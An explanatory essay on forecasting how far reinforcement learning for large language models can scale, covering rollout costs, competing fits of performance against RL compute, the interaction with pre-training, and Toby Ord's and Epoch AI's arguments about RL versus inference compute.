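# Forecasting how far reinforcement learning for large language models can scale

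## What is being scaled, and what a forecast has to answer

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a late stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first widely used model to draw its reasoning ability from this kind of RL. Developers have since increased the computation used for RL from a small share of the training total to a large one. Forecasters disagree about how much further that growth can go and what it would achieve.

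### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch, the software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters and pre-train on tens of trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but the continuation may not solve the problem in the prompt. RL is used to make it do so more often.

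The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its procedure. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step for its R1-Zero model drew 32 questions and had the model attempt each of them 16 times, which makes 512 attempts. One complete attempt, from prompt to score, is a rollout. The attempts at a question differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A simple program then graded them, comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one, or running submitted code against test cases. (A task together with its software and its grader is an environment.)

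Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer. Each of those scores 1, the other twelve score 0, and the group average is 0.25. DeepSeek's method turns each score into an "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse an attempt did than its siblings:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The software then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the four correct attempts more probable and those of the twelve wrong attempts less probable, and limits how far a single update can move the model. The updated model makes the next set of attempts. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, and its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

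The score applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the update reinforces the mistake along with the fix. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however much computation the attempts used.

### Why a rollout is more like serving a user

In pre-training, a chip can process thousands of positions in a passage at once because the whole text already exists. In a rollout, the model has to generate each token before it can start on the next. The chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, and *SortedRL* (2026) points out that the speed of these memory reads limits rollouts more than the speed of arithmetic does, as in most systems that serve users.

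Production training frameworks therefore use a dedicated inference engine, the software that runs finished models, to generate rollouts, as *NgramRL* (2026) describes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) also split their chips into two groups, with "generators" producing attempts and "trainers" updating the parameters.

Generation takes up most of the training time in the systems researchers have measured. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that rollouts took 50–76% of the time of a training step, with the larger shares on workloads with longer responses. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 64–82%, with token-by-token decoding taking over 90% of the generation time. Some of the rollout time is spent waiting, because a step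 that needs every response before it can update the model lasts as long as the slowest one. In one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, the median response was 77 tokens long and the 99th percentile was 2,664. Across their workloads, the engines were idle for 17–57% of the rollout period. Their models had 14 and 32 billion parameters, far below the trillion of a leading model, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest runs. Those runs still generate responses token by token, however, so a technique that makes serving cheaper will usually make RL cheaper too.

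### Why a long attempt teaches little per token

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantified a second handicap in an essay for Oxford AIGI, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one token from the whole vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pre-training text. A partly trained model already predicts many tokens well, so Ord estimates that the realistic figure is about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

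A pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit of information. It provides the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result is less informative. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable guess for the length of an attempt in the o1 period, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, he guesses a million tokens per attempt. Overall, he estimates that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computing.

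The maths problem above shows where such ratios come from. At a success rate of one in four, each score provides about 0.81 bits, so the sixteen scores together provide about 13 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 160,000 tokens to get those 13 bits. In pre-training, the same number of tokens at 3 bits each would provide 480,000 bits, roughly 37,000 times as much.

Ord acknowledges that all of these are upper bounds. A model may absorb less than the text offers, a grader can convey more than one bit by awarding partial credit, and some bits are more useful than others, with the exact wording of a hasty internet comment being worth very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, bases its reply on that last concession. RL often brings strong gains within as few as ten steps, which would be hard to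 explain if only the number of bits mattered. A comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. Training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token supplies a dense signal from the same text, yet works less well than RL. The essay attributes the difference to the objective, since nearly everything that next-token prediction teaches has no bearing on whether the attempt succeeds. It relies here on general experience in the field and cites no particular experiment, but the explanation is plausible.

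Ord and his critic disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect RL to produce large gains on the tasks developers train for and much smaller ones elsewhere. The 2026 essay adds that RL can only take a model slightly beyond what it can already nearly do, so pre-training has to bring it close first.

RL needs more compute because it provides little information per unit of computation, but this alone doesn't make its returns fall off faster. If a model learned a ten-thousandth as much from RL per unit of computation at every scale, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right and keep the same slope. The returns fall off faster only if the information per unit of computation keeps shrinking as training grows, which happens when developers move on to longer and longer tasks.

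### Units

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, according to the figure the research organisation Epoch AI used in a 2025 analysis of reasoning models. A person doing one operation a second would need about 30 million years to do what the chip does in one second.

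RL compute means all the computation in the RL stage of a model's final training run, both generating attempts and updating the model. It excludes the experiments before that run, which Epoch AI warns might cost far more than the run itself. A tenfold step multiplies RL compute by ten, so six such steps multiply it by a million.

The RL ratio is a model's RL compute divided by its pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates a ratio of 20% for DeepSeek-R1. For the related model R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues give 3.75%, citing DeepSeek and counting in chip-hours. The unit matters because RL keeps chips less busy than pre-training does, as the forum post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* notes. But converting chip-hours to FLOP would lower the 3.75%, widening the gap with Epoch AI's estimate. Published RL ratios therefore need wide margins of error, even for a developer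 as open as DeepSeek.

Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time it answers, whereas training compute is used once, to build the model. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a second essay from October 2025, Ord insists on separating the two because RL also enables a model to make good use of much longer reasoning, so part of what looks like a gain from training comes from using more inference compute.

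The last unit is the gigawatt, a billion watts, which is the usual measure for the largest data centres. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

### Four things that "RL can keep scaling" may mean

In the physical sense, the phrase means that enough chips, electricity and buildings will exist for another tenfold step. A forecaster can accept this and still doubt that anyone will pay for it. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the economics of training, extrapolates the recent trend in spending to a training system that costs $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030. It describes the first as borderline plausible and argues that the second probably can't happen unless AI has crossed enough capability thresholds by then. This forecast is about investors' willingness to pay, so it would apply even if all the components were available.

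More spending and hardware also do not guarantee better performance. Khatri and colleagues fitted their results with a curve that flattens towards a ceiling, the level that a fixed model on fixed tasks would approach with unlimited compute. A developer near that ceiling could keep buying chips and see very little improvement. Even when performance rises, the gain may not matter to users. A model that goes from 90% to 93% on a competition exam has improved, but someone who uses it to draft letters may never notice. A perceptible gain is one that people can detect in ordinary use, without a benchmark.

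Epoch AI's 2025 analysis shows how a forecast can be right about RL compute but wrong about performance. RL compute had just grown tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Epoch AI reasoned that at this pace, RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning models might then slow as well. But even if RL compute follows this path exactly, progress may not slow, because better methods and tasks could raise the performance gained per FLOP. Epoch AI allowed for this at the time, and in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) it argued that considerable progress of this kind had probably occurred since o1 and o3. This was a judgement, because developers publish so little about their RL runs.

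### The argument for a slowdown

The argument is a chain with contributions from several people. Ord supplied most of it, *Slowdown After 2028* makes the case about finance, and the last link carries Ord's conclusion over from benchmarks to users. In full it runs:

1. Returns are logarithmic. Each tenfold step in RL compute adds roughly the same amount of performance, so every further gain of equal size costs ten times as much as the one before.
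2. Early growth was cheap because the base was small. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only about 9% to the total.
3. That room is nearly used up, since RL compute at the leading developers has reached or is approaching the scale of pre-training.
4. Further steps multiply the whole budget. From an RL ratio of 1, the next tenfold step makes the total 5.5 times as large, and the one after that multiplies it by about nine.
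5. Construction and finance cannot keep pace with budgets that grow in this way.
6. The growth that remains possible buys improvements too small for users to notice.

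## How performance rises with RL compute

The argument for a slowdown assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of RL compute improves performance by the same amount. Some training runs have followed this pattern. In one of the largest published experiments, however, each doubling within a single training run produced a smaller gain than the last, until performance almost stopped improving. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over the short ranges of compute that researchers have tested, but they lead to very different forecasts for a thousandfold increase.

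### The saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted the results with this formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, measured here in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and R(C) is the pass rate after that much compute. R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

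With the invented but realistic values R0 = 0.25, A = 0.61, Cmid = 3,000 GPU-hours and B = 0.8, the pass rate at 3,000 GPU-hours is 0.43, halfway between its starting value and its ceiling. It is about 0.56 at 30,000 GPU-hours, 0.60 at 300,000 and 0.61 at 3 million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 13 percentage points, the second adds 4, and the third adds less than one.

Well past the midpoint, each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by roughly 10^B, which is 6.3 in the illustration. The real curves were steeper. In the larger runs, B was between 1.09 and 2.44, and it was 1.92 for the standard version of ScaleRL, the training procedure the team recommends. With that value, a tenfold increase in compute from the midpoint takes the model from half of its total gain to about 99% of it.

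The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for the longest run. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run and extended it, and the rest of the run stayed close to the extension. They repeated the test on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000.

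These predictions were successful but fairly easy. The fit for the long run puts the ceiling on its pass rate at 0.645. According to that fit, the model had made 93% of the gain from its starting point to that ceiling by the halfway point, and 98% by the end. The second half of the run therefore tested the forecast where the curve was almost flat and the pass rate could rise by at most about three points.

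The choice of formula affected the estimated ceiling more. Pre-training researchers normally fit a power law, which in this setting would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both times, which is about the level the run eventually reached. A power-law forecast from the early part of a run could therefore have been badly wrong about the ceiling.

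The team also gives a figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, on older chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish a run of that size in an hour. A run a thousand times larger would occupy the cluster for about six weeks, and the fitted curve implies that it would gain less than a point and a half if it used the same model and problems. No developer would spend its money that way, so this curve can't serve directly as a forecast for the industry.

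### What raises the ceiling and what only changes the speed

The same study compared many variations of the training procedure. Some let the model approach the same performance ceiling sooner, while others changed the ceiling.

One of the biggest improvements came from addressing a rounding problem. The generators and the trainers each calculate the probability of every token, and rounding makes their results differ slightly. The update uses the ratio of the two probabilities, so the mismatch corrupts the learning signal. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

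Replacing the update rule DAPO with CISPO raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. Under DAPO, the model stops learning from a token in a successful attempt once the token's probability has risen too far since the attempt was generated. CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model continues to learn from it. Allowing longer attempts slowed progress at first but then raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and larger batches had a similar effect.

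Other choices mostly affected speed. These included how the software averages over attempts, how it normalises the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. The study is inconsistent about the method of coordinating generators and trainers. Its summary lists this method among the choices that affect speed, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the ceiling.

When the improvements are combined, it is even harder to tell which ones raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues removed the components of ScaleRL one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, which is no more than the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Removing even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped Scout. Apparently several of the components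 protect against the same failures. The earlier ceiling of 0.52 was partly due to a fault in the training procedure, but a developer could have mistaken it for a limit of the model.

Some procedures become unstable before they reach a ceiling, and more compute can then make the model worse. The team's starting version became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the attempts were hitting the length limit. The smooth curve therefore describes only procedures that stay stable.

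Scout's ceiling was 0.71, the highest in the study, and it overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. (This comparison leaves out what it cost to pre-train the larger model.)

A ceiling therefore holds only for a fixed model, fixed tasks and a fixed procedure. Its value, A, also depends on the test problems, and is lower for the same model when the problems are harder. Between releases, developers start from a stronger pre-trained model, allow longer attempts and add new environments, and each change puts them on a new curve. So performance across releases can keep rising with the logarithm of compute even if every individual run flattens. How long this can last depends partly on the supply of new tasks.

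### The straight line

Ord took his logarithmic slopes from charts that OpenAI had published. More recent evidence from a large developer comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a new reasoning model. Meta reports "log-linear growth" in performance on the training tasks as RL continued, and smooth improvement on a separate set of tasks that the model had not seen in training. In the log-linear law, compute enters only through its logarithm:

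R(C) = R0 + Blin × log(C / Cref)

Blin is the slope, and Cref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score R0. Unlike the saturating curve, the line has no ceiling.

Meta measured compute in training steps, which complicates comparison with other studies because a step takes more compute as the model learns to write longer answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same runs against both steps and GPU-hours. One model gained about 18 points on the AIME 2024 competition per tenfold increase in steps, but only about 13 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. The line stays roughly straight in either unit, but measuring in steps overstates the returns to compute.

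Over a short range, a saturating curve looks like a straight line. In the illustration above, a line through the midpoint with the same slope as the curve there is still within about a tenth of a percentage point of the curve at 6,000 GPU-hours, twice the midpoint. At 300,000 GPU-hours, the line gives a pass rate of 0.76 and the curve gives 0.60. At 3 million, the line gives 0.93 and the curve 0.61. Another tenfold increase in compute takes the line above 1, which is impossible for a pass rate.

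Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the resemblance. In their model of RL, a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Training shifts probability towards strategies that work. They simplify to a single training problem, and assume that the skill of carrying out a strategy has stopped improving. If p is the probability of choosing a valid strategy, its growth is then approximately

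rate of change of p = constant × [p(1 − p)]²

Progress is fastest when the model tries a valid strategy with probability p = 0.5. It is slow when valid strategies are rare, because the model seldom tries one, and when they are nearly certain, because little is left to correct. Both the saturating curve and the straight line approximate the solution over a limited interval, with an error that shrinks as the square of the interval's width. In the worked cases, the error is at most a few percentage points.

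So neither formula is the underlying law, even in this simplified setting. The equation does eventually saturate, and as p nears 1, each tenfold increase in training time cuts the remaining gap to about a tenth of its size. But p can't exceed 1 by definition, so this shows only that progress on one problem must end, not how soon a developer with a changing set of problems will run out of gains.

Cheng and colleagues then tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the formulas to the results up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total compute. The predictions held up well for mathematics and for the average over five benchmarks, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

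The two copies' scores fitted different formulas. Scores for the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while scores for the copy trained on both subjects began to flatten, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

The ceilings from these fits are also fragile. On the benchmark MATH500, the fitted ceiling reached 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed, for the maths-only copy and was about 90% for the copy trained on both subjects. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the same data gave the copy trained on both subjects a ceiling of 48.5% when the team counted compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted it in steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values do not establish long-run limits.

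They also tested the models on subjects outside the training data, where scores did not always rise. After maths training, Qwen's score on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, but its score on a test of calling outside software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Gemma 3, a Google model trained on the same problems, did the opposite, falling from 69.3% to 65.0% on planning and rising from 43.3% to 52.6% on tool use. Khatri and colleagues found that gains on held-out maths problems went together with gains on AIME, but AIME is also a maths test, so this only shows transfer between similar tasks.

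A thousandfold increase in compute is about ten doublings. The test by Cheng and colleagues and the long run by Khatri and colleagues each cover one doubling, and the Scout run covers one and a half. These studies can help a developer decide whether to let a run continue until next week. For the next thousandfold increase, they provide two candidate formulas but no way to choose between them.

### How pre-training changes the returns

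The curves so far each describe a single pre-trained model. A 2026 study by Zelin Tan and colleagues instead fitted power laws to the mathematical performance of Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This 144-fold range makes it possible to check whether results from small models carry over to larger ones in the same family, though the largest still has less than a tenth of the trillion parameters of today's leading systems. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the study tested its models only on held-out problems from the same source as the training problems, so its fits don't show whether performance in other subjects scales the same way.

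Researchers would have to repeat both pre-training and RL many times to learn how a developer should divide a budget between them, which is far too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pre-trained small language models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on the moves of human games from the website Lichess. They then trained the models briefly on examples of reasoning written entirely in chess moves, before applying RL on chess puzzles. A model scored 1 if it played every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

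Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, they arrived at a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log CRL − log Cref)

Here L is the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens, CRL the RL compute, and Cref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at Cref, and g gives the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute.

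Pre-training affected both a model's score after a given amount of RL and how fast the score rose with more RL compute. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased. Models that had seen more tokens improved faster. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and model size made a smaller contribution. A developer that also scales up pre-training therefore gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which a forecast that extends last year's slope leaves out. If pre-training stops growing, one source of improvement in the slope disappears.

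The best RL share of the compute budget also rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. With little compute, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, since RL cannot improve a weak model much. Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to compare budgets they hadn't tried, and estimated a best RL share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

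A share of 28% corresponds to an RL ratio of about 0.39, while the argument for a slowdown supposes that leading developers are at or near a ratio of 1. The chess results can't show that these developers already use too much of their compute for RL, because the best share was still rising at the largest budgets tested. The largest budget in the simulation was only 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed would complete in under twelve days. Chess pre-training also consists of chess games, so it is unusually close to the task that the models will face. The best share for software work, where most pre-training text is about something else, could be quite different.

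Shen and colleagues also counted compute in FLOP. RL uses chips less fully than pre-training does, so a developer that pays for chips by the hour may spend more on a given share of RL than the law implies.

A further test, outside chess, applied the same RL on maths problems to 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pre-training again led to higher scores and a steeper slope, which makes the dependence on pre-training more credible for ordinary language models. Because the test used only one model size, it is weak evidence about the best division of compute between pre-training and RL.

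### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

RL can raise a model's pass rate by enabling it to solve new problems or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, the gains stop once the model reliably solves every problem the pre-trained model could sometimes solve.

Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts does, and if each succeeds with probability p, then

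Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts adds almost nothing to Pass@1, but the model has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024). In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models before RL matched or beat their RL-trained versions when given many attempts per problem, and argued that RL mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. Mingjie Liu and colleagues found instead that prolonged RL increased the range of problems a model could solve.

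Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes, sometimes for the same model. The table gives their percentages before and after RL on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen3 | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
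| BoxNet (planning) | Qwen3 | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| BoxNet (planning) | Gemma 3 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

The AIME rows are weak evidence because each competition has 30 questions and neither change is statistically significant. The drop in 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The rise in 2025 also comes from two questions.

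Lucky guesses also complicate these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would reach a Pass@1024 of about 64%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the original Qwen model reached 100% at 1,024 attempts, which is weak evidence of its knowledge of science. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Xumeng Wen and colleagues in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer changed such comparisons.

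BoxNet is better evidence because the model has to write a complete plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets, which is much harder to get right by chance. Coverage rose for both models. On one puzzle, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Gemma's overall Pass@1 still fell, because it lost more successes on the puzzles it could already solve than it gained on new ones.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after RL, using another language model to sort 16 answers per question from each stage by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear among the original model's 16. On one coding question, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search, which is much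 faster.

Sixteen answers are a small sample, though. A method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of samples this size, so many of these "new" methods were probably just uncommon. In a mathematical model by Cheng and colleagues, RL only changes how often a language model picks strategies from a fixed library. That alone can raise or lower Pass@1024, so a rise doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability. Since a language model gives every possible text some probability, the effect of RL can always be described as reweighting.

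A more useful question is how rare a solution can be before RL fails to find it. Shen and colleagues studied this in chess, where they could examine the probability a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves, and Pass@16 barely improved in the larger models. After RL, the models considered more alternatives but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Meta reports that Pass@16 rose log-linearly for Muse Spark and takes this as a sign that RL did not reduce the diversity of its reasoning, but the result is for training tasks, where RL had directly rewarded correct answers.

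The amount of RL compute also affects whether a model finds rare solutions. The Qwen maths run had 200 steps of 512 questions, so the model saw each of its 48,000 problems about twice, with 16 attempts each time. If it could solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, it had only about a 3% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from. It could still improve on that problem by practising on related ones, and a longer run with more attempts would find more of the rare solutions directly. This may partly explain why prolonged training has widened coverage in some experiments. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts would remain out of reach at any of these scales, unless easier problems or better pre-training first made it more likely.

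## What RL buys compared with longer thinking and more pre-training

A developer can also raise a model's score by letting it reason longer, or by pre-training a stronger model before RL begins. Toby Ord bases his case for a slowdown on comparing RL with these alternatives. In October 2025 he estimated that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in inference compute, and about a million-fold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next.

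### How much came from longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord first asks how much of the improvement in an early reasoning model came from RL itself. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it was built from, the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.7's scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, and the older model's score lies slightly below that line. Ord attributes the gap at equal length to RL and the rise along the line to longer reasoning.

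| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest that RL and longer reasoning each contributed about half of the gain. They estimated the effect of RL alone from the reasoning model's performance with its thinking switched off. But that version still wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from length.

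The split describes one pair of models from one company, and the straight line can't hold near 0% or 100%. Ord says that the RL boost would still be the smaller of the two with an S-shaped curve. The third column has a bigger problem, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and RL taught its successor to do so. The gain from longer reasoning therefore comes from RL and inference compute together, and "mostly inference" describes where the compute is spent more than what caused the gain.

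### From two charts to a million-fold

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 paper version of his October essay, compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute. In one chart the inference compute varies, and in the other the RL compute. The argument has five steps:

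1. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold step.
2. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold step.
3. The RL slope is about half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% took two steps of inference and would take four of RL, which is a factor of 10,000.
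4. Andy Jones (2021) and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) had estimated that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold steps.
5. Each of those three steps costs two steps of RL, making six in all, or a factor of a million. Pre-training compute grew about 100-fold between successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so this is the price in RL of one such jump.

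Under the rule, 10 times more RL helps about as much as 3 times more inference, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

Ord checked the rule against later models. In a chart from the launch of o3, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training, three for o1 and a fourth for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the first reading. He then compared how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and on GPQA Diamond.

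RL can be a better use of extra compute than inference even though its curve has half the slope. On a logarithmic curve, the gain from one more unit of compute equals the slope divided by the compute already used, so RL gives more per extra unit as long as the developer uses less than half as much compute on RL as on inference. That was clearly the case when RL used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, which is why Ord calls the early growth in RL a good deal. If RL and inference share one compute budget and the lines stay straight, his slopes imply that the best split is two parts inference to one part RL at every budget size. In the online discussion of his essay, he instead suggested two tenfold increases in inference for every one in RL, which would make RL an ever smaller share of the total.

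Ord still expects cheap growth to end soon. In his October essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the November version, he allows for "a jump or two", from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

### How much weight the slopes can bear

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that Ord was estimating slopes from a few points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord's November version had already partly addressed the first objection by reproducing a later copy of the o1 charts in which OpenAI labels the relative compute. The labels confirm that each chart spans a factor of 100 in compute, but OpenAI still hasn't published the absolute amounts.

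Small changes in how the charts are read affect the first estimate less than the second. Read literally, the o1 chart shows a rise from 33% to 66% over two steps. At that rate, gaining 60 points would take 3.6 steps of RL, or a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000. The o3 chart gives about 7,400. Using the literal o1 reading in the comparison with pre-training gives about 280,000 instead of a million. All of these factors are very large, and even the lower ones would not help a developer who hoped to get a GPT-sized jump from RL alone.

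The conversion in step 4 is less well supported. Jones studied board games, and both of the works behind the conversion appeared before o1, so neither could have tested a language model that had learned to reason at length through RL. The argument also combines two kinds of improvement. The slopes come from a school mathematics competition, whereas the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 improved nearly everything the model did. RL on mathematics might raise a mathematics score with little compute while barely improving translation, in which case no single conversion rate would apply to both.

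GPT-5 is a weaker test of Ord's rule than it seems, because OpenAI has not published how much RL the model received. Ord says only that the result would fit a further tenfold increase. If the true increase was thirtyfold, RL's returns were worse than his rule implies, and if it was threefold they were better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training, the stage that includes RL, on a smaller model. This supports the general picture but doesn't establish how much RL increased.

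Epoch AI also objected in February that better methods can steepen the curve. It cited the ScaleRL experiments, in which the improved procedure's curve was more than twice as steep as an older one's, though these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL at first, because it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI argues that developers have since put much of their effort into subjects beyond mathematics and coding, and that broader and better tasks have probably raised the returns.

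Doubling the slope of RL scaling would change Ord's figures a great deal. Increasing RL compute 100 times would then help as much as increasing inference compute 100 times, and a GPT-sized jump would take a thousandfold increase in RL compute instead of a million-fold one. A method that makes each unit of compute three times as effective would shift the whole curve by about half an order of magnitude without changing its slope. The developer would get that gain only once, and each later tenfold increase in compute would still add only as many points as before.

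### Attempts that grow longer during training

Ord had linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each RL score. A commenter named Jacob objected that a constant handicap shifts the curve without flattening it. If a score rises as s × log C, where C is compute and s is the slope, and RL needs k times as much compute at every scale, then

score = s × log(C / k) = s × log C − s × log k

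The slope is still s. Ord agreed that his theory was the wrong kind of explanation for the observation. The 10,000-fold estimate still stood, because it came from the charts, but it was now unexplained. The explanation matters for a forecast because if something that developers can control makes the slope shallow, they may be able to make it steeper.

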